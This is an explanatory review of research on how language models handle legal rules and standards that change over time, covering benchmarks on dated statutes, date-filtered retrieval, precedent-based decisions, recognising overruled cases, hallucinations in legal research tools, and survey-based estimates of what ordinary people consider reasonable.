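To build their benchmark, Prior and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write questions and answers from successive versions of six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then reviewed 697 of these and kept 312. The rejected ones included questions with the same legal result under either version.

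The questions fall into three classes. In 115 of them, the governing rule took effect after 1 November 2024, which the researchers used as the training cutoff. In 113, an older version of a single provision governs. The remaining 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

The models answered alone, with web search, and with each of two retrieval systems that filter by date. In both systems, software finds the date in the question by matching text patterns, and the model names the relevant statute. One system then finds the six pieces of text closest to the question and supplies the full sections they come from. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose the sections.

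Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on outcome, reasoning, legal basis and choice of version. The table shows the percentage of answers with a perfect score for outcome, then the percentage for reasoning. Ranges cover the two retrieval systems.

| Questions | Model | Alone | Web search | Filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended after the cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 3 | 83 / 46–50 |
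| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 0 | 63 / 17 | 83–87 / 50–51 |
| Older version, one provision | GPT-5.2 | 50 / 12 | 47 / 26 | 73 / 45–48 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 4 | 64 / 42 | 79–81 / 49–53 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 4 | 40 / 5 | 44–50 / 26–34 |
| Older version, several provisions | GPT-5.2 | 43 / 5 | 39 / 8 | 57–62 / 18–29 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 0 | 64 / 32 | 74–79 / 29–37 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 / 0 | 30 / 1 | 39–45 / 7–12 |

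Many of the questions can be answered yes or no, so guessing would be right about half the time. Without retrieval, GPT-5.1 did worse than that on the post-cutoff questions, mainly because it applied superseded rules. Its choice of version earned a perfect score in only 14% of answers. Filtered retrieval raised that to 73–75%. Retrieval also improved the answers when an older version governed, so it reduced errors from applying a version that was too new as well as one that was out of date.

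The scores for models working alone may be somewhat too low. Their instructions were to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient, but in this setting they received no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 post-cutoff questions. On the other hand, the training text could include amendments that took effect after the cutoff. The Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024) records that the Bundestag passed the act containing the tenancy change on 26 September 2024, so a model trained on text up to November could have learned of the change before it took effect.

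The benchmark also does not show how much of the improvement came from the filter and how much from having statutes in the prompt. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for a subset of questions, but they give no figures.

Retrieval helped DeepSeek V3.2 much less than the other models. On older versions of a single provision, its share of correct outcomes rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, compared with 23 for GPT-5.2 and at least 43 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers did not test DeepSeek on the post-cutoff questions because they had no reliable cutoff date for it. The answering model also helps choose the texts, so DeepSeek's smaller gains may come from picking the wrong statute or from misapplying the right one.

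### Web search favours recent law

Letting the model search the web is easier than maintaining a dated collection of statutes, but it did not reliably improve results. Web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal, while GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than without it.

To check whether the age of the law mattered, Prior and colleagues divided the questions about older versions into those with events before and after 30 October 2014. With web search, the models' outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher for the later events. The average difference across all settings was 0.04 to 0.06, and the difference was statistically significant only with web search. Search engines probably caused this difference by favouring recent pages, which contain the current wording of a statute. The models' own knowledge showed no clear skew of this kind.

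A dated collection can be hard to obtain, however. Germany has no official public database of past consolidated statutes in machine-readable form, so the researchers used buzer.de, a privately run website. France publishes the full version history of each article through an official service.

### What the French benchmark found

Cymbler and colleagues used that service to collect 32,436 versions of articles from French tax legislation, with effective dates from 1938 to 2031. One article on tax-exempt income has 94 versions. They then tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 209 questions about 33 articles. A typical question is what rate or threshold applied on a particular date. An answer counts as correct only if it includes both the right article number and the right figure.

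| What the model received | Correct answers, average of eleven models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by the retrieval system, in the versions for the date | 98.3% |

The retrieval system behind the last row finds the article first, then chooses the version. Its index contains up to three versions of each article (the oldest, the newest and one from the middle), which is enough to recognise the topic. After finding five likely articles, it looks up the version of each that applied on the date in the question. The right version was among the five for 99% of the questions. The few failures happened because the system missed the article, and choosing the version no longer caused any.

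The researchers kept only questions that none of the tested models had answered correctly in four attempts, which explains most of the 3.0%. They also removed questions whose answer still appeared in the current text. For 208 of the 209 remaining questions, a system limited to current law could not have found the right figure in the text, so the 2.7% is partly a result of how they built the test. These figures therefore do not mean that models get 97% of French tax questions wrong without version-aware retrieval.

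The 98.3% also comes from favourable conditions, because 84% of the questions included the article number, which makes the article much easier to find. Outsiders can check the published answers but cannot rerun the proprietary retrieval system. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject, since Cymbler and Guez work at Talia, a Paris company, and Fabre works at Databricks, which sells data and AI software.

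A larger limitation is that the questions only require stating what the rule was, which a model can do by copying a figure from the prompt. In the terms used for Arden, this tests the surface answer. The experiment left out the benchmark's separate set of 43 calculation questions, such as finding the tax due on a given profit, and had no questions comparing the law before and after a reform. The French results therefore show that a system can select the right version almost every time when the question states a date and concerns one article. The German benchmark gives better evidence about judgment because its questions require a decision on a set of facts.

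### Grading by a model or against fixed answers

The two studies also differ on grading. Cymbler and colleagues use software to check for the article number and the figure. They argue that a model used as a judge could make the same error it is supposed to detect. A judge that has memorized the current 25% rate, for example, might accept 25% as the answer for 2018.

This objection is weaker against the German study, whose judge compared each answer with an expert-checked reference answer. Prior and colleagues also had a legal expert grade 192 of the answers independently. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for outcomes and 0.75 overall, but only 0.55 for legal basis, where graders have to decide which provisions an answer needed to cite. It was also lower for answers that models gave alone or with web search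 than for those based on retrieval. The outcome figures are therefore fairly reliable, but those for legal basis are less certain.

Fixed answers avoid such disputes but reveal little about a model's reasoning. They can't show, for example, whether it understood why an email satisfies section 574b. The check on the article number adds little, because a model can often copy the number from the question. To test reasoning at scale, researchers need either expert graders or a model whose grading they have checked.

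### Storing the law as a graph

Some critics argue that developers should stop treating statutes as a collection of similar texts. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, argues that a provision's validity matters, meaning whether it was in force on the relevant date, where it stands in the statute and which official act gave it effect. Text similarity measures none of these. The meaning of a passage can also depend on other provisions. A passage in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution names "religious entities and temples of any cult", but only the clause above it shows that the article forbids taxing them.

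The alternative is a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) treats a statute, each of its articles and each dated version of an article as separate items. Software can then look up the text of an article on a given date instead of guessing the version from its wording. The later work adds amending acts as items that link each old version to its replacement, and distinguishes the date a norm takes effect from the date officials recorded it. A graph could also store the date from which a rule applies to particular cases, which would help with the transitional rule for German commercial leases. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) proposes a fixed set of functions for searching such a graph. The language model would choose among these functions and put the results into words, but it would not decide which version was valid.

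There is little evidence yet that the extra structure improves answers. de Martim reports no benchmark comparison, and Cymbler and colleagues reached 98.3% with version dates and no graph. Graphs would probably help most with cases that the French questions leave out, such as those with transitional rules or definitions in other sections. They are expensive because legal experts have to map each statute and keep the graph current, and each country needs its own version.

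This approach does not cover open-textured standards, as de Martim acknowledges. A graph can record a court ruling that changes how a provision applies, but it does not determine whether an employer acted reasonably. Belmar's labour code has the same wording in 2019 and 2026, so a filter on its statutes would return the same text for both refusals.

### Right outcomes with incomplete reasons

GPT-5.1 on its own reached the right outcome in 40% of the post-cutoff cases but never earned a perfect score for reasoning in them. A model could, for instance, correctly accept the tenant's email because it wrongly believes that email was always enough. Grading only outcomes would credit the model with knowing the amendment.

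The rise from 40% to 83% with filtered retrieval is good evidence that the supplied norm changed how the model decided cases, because the reviewers had rejected questions with the same result under the old and new versions. However, in at least a third of all answers, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome with reasoning that was not fully correct.

The reasoning in most of these answers was probably only partly faulty, since the average reasoning score was at least 0.78 out of 1 even though only about half the answers earned a perfect score. Choosing the wrong version of the statute can't explain most of the gap, because 73–75% of answers scored perfectly on version choice. Missing provisions are a more likely cause. For example, section 574b requires text form, but section 126b defines it, and a model that read only section 574b could still guess correctly that an email qualifies.

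The results for questions about several provisions fit this explanation. When Claude Opus 4.5 chose sections from the table of contents, it reached the correct outcome on 81% of questions about one provision and 79% of questions about several, but the share of answers with fully correct reasoning fell from 49% to 37%. Some of the gap may also come from a strict or inconsistent judge.

Incomplete reasoning matters when a second decision depends on the first. Suppose a model reads Arden's amendment and concludes that the clerk's employer acted unlawfully, but only because it considers an unexplained refusal unfair. Its conclusion is right, but it has missed that her request counts as granted, so it could still misjudge her later dismissal. Neither benchmark includes such follow-up questions.

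## Do retrieved court decisions change judgments under standards such as reasonableness?

The wording of Belmar's labour code has not changed, so a retrieval system would have to supply court decisions, and the model would have to infer from them what now counts as reasonable. Experiments on refund requests and content moderation suggest that past decisions can change the outcome in many close cases. There is far less evidence that models give a new decision more weight than the older ones it replaces.

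### Three decisions about one word

Suppose the payroll clerk asks about her refusal of March 2026, and a search of Belmar's case law returns three invented decisions.

| Invented decision | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Highest court, 2008 | Insurance clerk, two days a week at home | Refusal reasonable, because the employer wanted people on the premises |
| Labour court, 2015 | Payroll clerk, three days a week at home | Refusal reasonable, following the 2008 decision |
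| Highest court, 2024 | Museum archivist, mornings at home for cataloguing | Refusal unreasonable, because a preference for presence is not enough; overrules the 2008 decision |

A Belmar lawyer would rely on the 2024 decision and tell the clerk that her employer probably acted unreasonably. But two of the three decisions favour the employer, and a similarity search would probably rank the 2015 one first because it most resembles her case. None of them states the present standard in full. The 2024 court rejected one reason for refusing but didn't list which reasons would be good enough, so a reader has to infer those from later cases.

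A date filter solves only part of this problem. For the March 2019 refusal, it could remove the 2024 decision if Belmar does not apply new rulings to earlier conduct. For 2026 it removes nothing, because judgments have no expiry date. The 2015 decision is especially hard to catch because no court overruled it by name, though it lost its basis when the 2008 decision was overruled. Lawyers check for such problems in a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision, but an ordinary similarity search does not use one.

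Always following the newest decision would not be safe either. If a lower court had decided the archivist's case, the highest court's 2008 ruling would still stand.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) write in *Hallucination-Free?* that judges build case law one decision at a time, so an answer may depend on several documents from different years and courts. They add that if the question is new, there may be no document that settles it.

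### Finding passages that explain a vague term

The search can at least look for passages in which judges explain the word. Wang and Savelka (2026), in *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 42 terms from federal statutes in the United States Code, using an existing set of 26,959 sentences from American judgments. Law students had graded each sentence from 0, if it added nothing to the statute, to 3, if it was written to elaborate on the term's meaning.

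For the fine-tuning method, they trained ModernBERT, a small model that scores text instead of writing it, on the students' grades. For the prompting method, they gave large language models a short version of the grading guidelines and asked for the probability of each grade. They then ranked the sentences by expected grade,

score = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃,

where p₃ is the probability of grade 3, and so on. A sentence with equal chances of a 1 and a 3 therefore scores 2.

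The measure of success was NDCG, which is 1 when the most useful sentences come first. A sentence of grade g in position i contributes (2^g − 1) ÷ log₂(i + 1), and NDCG is the total divided by the highest possible total. For sentences with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, the total is 7 + 0 + 1.5 = 8.5. The best order would give 8.9, so NDCG is 0.96.

Over the first ten sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 and the best version of ModernBERT scored 0.66. However, prompting did better only with strong models. GPT-4o scored 0.51 with the same method, and a larger fine-tuned model from earlier work had already reached 0.79.

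These scores measure how well a model finds useful passages, but no model in the study had to use those passages to decide a case. The grades also don't reflect whether a passage is still good law, so Belmar's 2008 explanation of "reasonably" would earn a 3 even if a later decision overruled it. ModernBERT's score fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when the researchers added the paragraph around each sentence, although more context might help a model recognize when a judge is describing a rule only to reject it.

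### Letting past cases decide

Case law grounding uses the retrieved cases to reach a decision. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, whose first version dates from 2023, designed it for decisions that depend on a community's own standards. It has three steps:

1. The software compares embeddings to find the past cases most similar to the new one, 15 of them in the main experiments.
2. The model reads the new case beside one past case at a time. It marks the past case as a precedent if the similarities support the same decision, or as inapplicable if a critical difference separates them.
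3. The software takes the consensus of the decisions recorded for the chosen precedents.

Precedents are binding in this version, meaning that they determine the outcome automatically. When precedents are advisory, the decision-maker reads them and then decides freely. Chen and Zhang tested advisory precedents only with people, because the full set of cases did not fit in the language model's prompt.

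They chose two tasks. The first was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The second was rating the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale as two groups of people would, those who had witnessed online abuse and those who had also been targets of it. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using binding precedents instead of written guidelines.

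| Community or group | People deciding | Language model deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity: witnesses | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Chen and Zhang suggest that AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators tolerate more doubtful posts, which would leave less for precedents to clarify.

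The large gains are little evidence of the model's own judgment, because the model only compares cases and the software copies the outcome. The results for people suggest that copying the outcome matters. In four of the five groups, participants who had read the same cases but could decide freely did not do significantly better than with guidelines. The exception was again AmItheAsshole, where advisory precedents raised accuracy by 20.0 points.

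The method could easily give the wrong answer for Belmar. It treats every recorded decision as correct, so if the model accepted all three as precedents, the employer would win by two to one. The experiments could not have exposed this problem because the precedents were on average no older than the test cases. Chen and Zhang had shuffled their cases before dividing them into the two groups.

### What happens when the model makes the decision

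Yao, Yang and colleagues have since tested language models with advisory precedents in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (2026). They gave the models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, then changed either the outcomes recorded for the past cases or the facts in them, leaving the request unchanged.

The policies were paraphrases of nine real ones, including the refund rules of Steam, an online games shop. One of the researchers wrote 310 requests, and the team kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some attempts and denied in others. In one request, a customer wants a refund after three hours of play because an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to discretion, much as a reasonableness standard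 would.

The three past cases matched the request except for a few details. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when all three cases were labeled "deny", and in six of six when those labels were changed to "approve".

The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate across the 65 requests. Without any past cases it was 55.1%.

| Outcome recorded for the past cases | Past facts support approval | Past facts support denial |
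|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points on average. But when no outcomes were shown, DeepSeek approved requests about 26 points less often alongside past cases with strong facts than alongside those with weak facts. The corresponding effects for GPT-5.6 Luna were in the same directions, at 32.7 and 21.0 points.

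As a result, DeepSeek was less likely to approve the new request after seeing three deserving requests marked "approve" than after seeing no past cases. One explanation is that a borderline request looks weak next to requests that clearly meet the rules. The same could happen to Belmar's clerk if the system retrieves decisions against employers who behaved much worse than hers. The model may then conclude that her employer was reasonable by comparison.

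Such a comparison could be good legal reasoning if it exposed a real weakness in the request. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. The facts of the past cases lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests these people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. The sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the two groups, but the facts clearly lowered approval even where approval was the right answer.

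Recorded outcomes mattered much less when the past cases were not near-copies. When the past cases were written for a different request under the same policy, changing their outcomes moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 for near-copies in the same experiment. The facts still had a large effect, at 22.3 points. Two real employment disputes seldom differ in only a few details, so the 9.0-point effect is probably the better guide to how much retrieved court decisions would change judgments.

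Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong outcomes by reversing a quarter of those in a store of past cases. An outdated decision is roughly like a wrong one to someone judging a case today. DeepSeek's decisions moved towards the reversed outcomes by 18.3 points when the reversals were random, and by 40.2 points when they were in the cases that the search ranked highest.

As a remedy, a second model decided each retrieved case afresh from its facts, and its decision replaced the stored one. This cut the shift to less than 10 points, but the second model introduced new errors. The improvement fell short of the researchers' target on the measure they had chosen in advance, which also counts those errors. The check would also work less well against outdated precedents than against clerical mistakes, because a model that still reflects Belmar's old view of home working would decide the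 payroll clerk's 2015 case as the court did.

### Recognising that a court has overruled a case

A model can discount Belmar's 2008 decision only if it recognises that the 2024 court overruled it. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* tests this skill on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, a majority of the court explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The researchers gave five models the full text of the later judgment (median length about 17,600 words) and set them three tasks.

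In the first task, the model had to name every case that the judgment overruled. In the second, it had to say whether the judgment overruled a particular earlier case, and the correct answer was always "true". In the third, it had to say whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with results for the first task split by the year of the later judgment.

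| Model | Named, 1810–1881 | Named, 1882–1953 | Named, 1954–2025 | Confirmed true overruling | Rejected impossible overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 54 | 82 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 72 | 75 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 25 | 39 | 6 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 97 |

The researchers conclude that the models rely on simple date logic. A model can reject the impossible question just by noticing that the supposedly overruling case came first, without understanding either judgment. This explanation is plausible for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 true overrulings but rejected every impossible one. It is less convincing for the weakest models. A model that answered "false" to everything would use no date logic, yet it would score 0% on the second task and 100% on the third,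 which is close to Qwen3's result.

The best models also made different kinds of error. GPT-5 almost never answered "unknown", but it wrongly denied 55 true overrulings. For a lawyer that is the worse mistake, because it makes an overruled case look like valid precedent. When a judgment overruled several cases, models often named only one. Dates didn't always prevent impossible answers. Flash-Lite said that a 1914 judgment had overruled a case from 1925.

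The decline on older cases is clear for GPT-5 but slight for Gemini 2.5 Pro after 1881, and the earliest period contains only 17 pairs. All five models date from 2025, so newer models may do better. However, the test cases were easy ones, because the dataset leaves out precedents that later courts only narrowed or discredited. It would also leave out a decision like Belmar's from 2015, which stopped being good law when the case it followed did.

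They also supplied the overruling judgment, which a model without retrieval would not have had. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) summarises tests in which models did best on cases several years behind current doctrine. Models would therefore be weak on a recent reversal such as Belmar's unless the system retrieved it.

### Errors in commercial research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that combine a language model with a publisher's database of case law. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues used more than 200 legal questions to test three of these tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

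The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. More than 60% of Ask Practical Law's answers were incomplete, because it declined to answer or gave no proper source. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

These rates cover every kind of false statement, so they don't measure how often a tool relied on overruled law. In one clear case, from a trial run that the researchers left out of their results, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. A tool that missed one of the most widely reported overrulings in decades could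 presumably also miss an obscure one, but a single case gives no error rate, and the publishers have had two years to improve their products.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, a mistake that a lawyer would not have caught by checking only that the case existed.

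### When the right decision is missing

If a developer's collection of Belmar's case law ended in 2023, the model's best response would be to tell the clerk that the available decisions may not settle her question. A model that always picks the closest match would instead apply the 2015 decision.

Demir tested whether models indicate when the right authority is missing. He used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US judgments in which a court cites another case and summarises its holding (the legal point it decided). CaseHOLD hides that summary, and the model must choose it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making the sixth option correct.

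Six generative models still picked one of the holdings, in anywhere from 38% of those items (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini). Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of those items, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the items that did contain the right holding. No generative model did that in more than 8%.

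Requiring two models to agree reduced wrong citations. Working alone, Gemini cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of all items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model gave the same one, the figure fell to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A law firm would probably accept that, because checking a citation costs less than filing a false one.

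Demir ran the generative models at their lowest reasoning settings and chose mostly small, cheap ones, so stronger systems might abstain more often. He also tested only one way in which authority can be missing. He names overruled cases as another. These may be harder to spot, because an overruled case can match the new facts perfectly.

### An untested question: does the newer decision count for more?

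None of these studies changes only the dates of the precedents to test whether the judgment changes. Yao and colleagues came closest, but they varied outcomes and facts. In their main experiments, the three past cases never had conflicting outcomes, so the model did not have to choose between an older decision and a newer one. The experiment that Prior and colleagues cite changed only the publication dates, which were invented, but it measured the order of search results.

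Such a test would not be hard to build. An evaluator could write two decisions of Belmar's highest court that reach opposite outcomes and don't mention each other, then ask the model about the clerk's March 2026 refusal. The evaluator would then swap the decisions' dates and ask again. The model's verdict should switch, because a court's later decision normally prevails over its earlier one.

Further versions would show whether the model uses the dates correctly. Swapping the dates of two decisions that agree should not change the answer. If the newer decision comes from a junior court, the older one should prevail. If the refusal took place in 2019, before the newer decision, the answer should depend on whether the prompt says that new rulings apply to earlier conduct. A model that always follows the newest document would pass the first test and the one with agreeing decisions but fail the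 other two.

### Should developers teach norms through cases?

A retrieved case affects only the answer for which the system retrieved it. Some researchers also want to train models on collections of cases. Caputo (2026) makes the legal argument for this in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. He has worked with the University of Washington group behind the approach since he first drafted the essay.

One weakness of written principles, Caputo argues, is that a model told to be just takes the meaning of "just" from its training text. He quotes Anthropic researchers who expected a model's reading of a broad principle to vary by language and era. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw the same problem in statutes. Every rule has a core of clear applications and a fringe where its application is unclear. Judges have to choose how to apply the rule in that fringe, and past cases show how they chose.

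People can also agree about a case while disagreeing about principles, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Two people in Belmar might both find the employer's refusal unreasonable, one because commuting wastes the clerk's time and the other because employers owe their staff an explanation. A collection of cases can record their verdict without settling whose reason is better.

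The Washington group's method starts with real questions, some of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. Experts identify the features that matter, such as a person's age or location. A language model then writes versions of each question that vary those features, and members of the public judge how an AI system should respond. When Caputo wrote the essay, the group had not yet trained a model on the results.

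One objection is that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a model can't determine from examples alone which similarities count. Sunstein accepts that reasoning by analogy needs some outside theory of relevance. To address this, Caputo proposes combining cases with principles and letting the public deliberate about both.

Another objection is that old cases may entrench old norms. A model trained on many past judgments may keep applying them after the community has abandoned them. One of Sunstein's own examples shows the danger. In 1993 he listed *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision on abortion rights, among the fixed points from which American lawyers reason. Caputo notes that it did not stay fixed, and the Supreme Court overruled it in *Dobbs*.

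Some delay is deliberate, because following precedent makes decisions predictable, which Sunstein considers one of its main benefits. A model that dropped a settled standard after one contrary case would be a poor guide to the law. But a higher court can end the delay by overruling a case, and a legislature can end it by passing a statute that reverses the case. A training collection has no such procedure unless its developer creates one, and removing a case from the collection does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

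Caputo's discussion of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggests a partial reply. Dworkin argued that customs of courtesy, such as taking off one's hat, can change while the value behind them stays the same. Caputo infers that a collection should include examples from different periods, so that a model can learn what connects them. The collection would then include both of Belmar's decisions, dated 2008 and 2024, as successive views of what employers owe their staff. Caputo says proposals like this need experiments, and a model might learn a blend of the two decisions instead of the change between them.

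The approach is harder to maintain for norms that courts don't rule on, such as whether people in Belmar find a flat refusal high-handed, because the developer would have to keep asking the public for new judgments.

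## Can survey evidence keep a model's view of community standards current?

A polling company can ask people in Belmar whether a flat refusal is high-handed, even if no court has ruled on the question. Where a legal standard refers to what ordinary people think, their answers are evidence of whether the standard has changed. A developer can put recent survey results in the model's prompt, or avoid paying for a survey by having a model estimate what people would say.

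Researchers have mostly tested whether models can estimate people's judgments. Models reproduce many patterns in how people judge reasonableness, but they are less reliable on the exact levels of those judgments and on how much people disagree. Matching an old survey doesn't show that a model will follow the next change in opinion. There seems to be no published experiment that gives a model new survey figures and then tests how it judges unseen cases.

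### Asking a model what ordinary people would say

*The Generative Reasonable Person* repeats three published experiments with language models in place of the participants. A model that states the law of negligence correctly may only be reproducing a textbook, so the paper mainly measures how the model's ratings shift when one detail of a case changes. Each case is presented in a new session so the model cannot adjust its answer to fit an earlier one. In the main version, the prompt also describes an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat, and tells the model to answer as that person would.

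The negligence experiment describes accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. It varies whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution, and whether it is cheap or costly. In the consent experiment, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give it away. The shop assistant lies either about the points, which the customer cares about, or about what the product is.

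| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence: added blame when the precaution is common (21-point scale) | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Negligence: added blame when the precaution is cheap | 1.1 (not significant) | 4.4 |
| Importance of the lie to the customer (1–7): lie about points / about product | 6.3 / 5.5 | 6.4 / 5.0 |
| Customer's consent (1–7): lie about points / about product | 4.7 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 2.1 |

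Like people, the models rated the lie about points as more important to the customer but also gave higher ratings for consent in that case. Legal doctrine would suggest less consent when the lie matters more. Each of the two rating differences appeared in seven of the eight models.

The levels of the models' ratings were less accurate. When the assistant lied about the points, people's average consent rating was above the scale's midpoint, while the models' was far below it. A regulator who relied on the models' ratings would wrongly conclude that the public sees little consent in that case.

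The contract experiment concerns a $2.99 fee in the small print that contradicts what the seller said. Like the public, all eight models rated the fee highest on how likely a court was to enforce it, lower on whether the customer had consented to it, and lowest on fairness. Five of the eight were closer overall to lay people than to a legally trained group, but chance could easily produce that result. It is also unclear who the legally trained people were, because the article describes them in one place as coming from Harvard and Yale law schools and in another as clerks in California courts.

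### A harder test of levels and disagreement

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) directly compared answers from 500 people and 26 models to 25 questions about amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. They asked about half the people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They asked each model only for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question, without giving it an invented person to imitate.

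The distribution of the models' answers differed significantly from that of people's answers on 23 of the 25 questions. On 19, the models tended to answer higher or lower than people did. The table shows the median answers to some of the questions with large differences.

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
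| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgment fairly well and that no question produced wildly different typical answers. The gap between 10 days and 90 days is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They also suggest that the models may favour governments and companies, but they did not design the questions to test this. The models may instead have been recalling legal figures, since US immigration law sets a 90-day period for carrying out a removal order.

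The models' answers also varied much less than people's did. Nearly all of them said a landlord must give 24 hours' notice, as if the law set a fixed rule instead of a standard. Courts often ask whether reasonable people could disagree, and a model that always answers 24 hours makes a disputed question look settled.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they count as a match. *The Generative Reasonable Person* mainly requires the model's judgments to shift in the same direction as the public's. It also reports that 23 of 24 average ratings in the contract experiment fell within one standard deviation of the public's, but two groups can meet that loose criterion and still differ consistently. The article warns that models are better at showing what matters to people than how much it matters. Knowing what matters may be enough for a judge asking whether common practice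 counts at all, but it is not enough for a regulator choosing a maximum detention period.

### Why agreement with past respondents is not enough

The three original experiments appeared in 2020 and 2021, while the models used to repeat them date from 2025. Those models would have scored just as well if their view of reasonableness had not changed since 2021. Patel and colleagues used a newer survey, but they ran it only once and have not yet done a planned comparison over time.

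To show that a model follows a shift in opinion, researchers need answers to the same survey question from before and after the shift. Saha and colleagues had such data and found that naming the survey year in the prompt changed the models' estimates too little. *The Generative Reasonable Person* recommends telling users a model's training cutoff and retraining regularly for some uses. It also recommends avoiding topics on which attitudes are changing quickly, but those are the topics on which a developer most needs an update.

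### Models with a time component

Some researchers have instead built time into the model. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' views since 1972. Their data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, and they reduced the answers to two options, such as agree and disagree.

Their system represents the question, the respondent and the survey period by 50 numbers each. A language model, Alpaca-7B, supplies the starting point for the question's numbers, while the system learns the other two sets from the survey answers. It joins the three sets into one list, x₀, and passes the list through layers of the form

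next x = x₀ ⊙ (Wx + b) + x,

where x is the output of the previous layer (x₀ at the start), ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and W and b are learned. The multiplication lets the effect of a period depend on the question and the person, so a given year can shift answers about marriage without shifting answers about tax. The final output is the probability that the person agrees. A weighted average over respondents gives an estimate for the whole population.

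To test the system, Kim and Lee hid all the answers to some questions in some years. When the hidden year came after every year for which the system had answers to the question, its estimates of public support were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points. In the 1990s, the survey stopped asking about the policy of busing Black and white children to each other's schools, but the system's estimate for 2019 was close to that year's Gallup poll result.

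However, the system had trained on answers that people surveyed in the hidden year gave to other questions, so this is not forecasting in the ordinary sense. It also relied very little on the numbers for the period. Kim and Lee measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a random "agree" answer above a random "disagree" one. Shuffling the period numbers lowered this only from 0.857 to 0.849, while shuffling the respondent numbers lowered it to 0.720. The system therefore learned about a new year mostly from what people said in that year.

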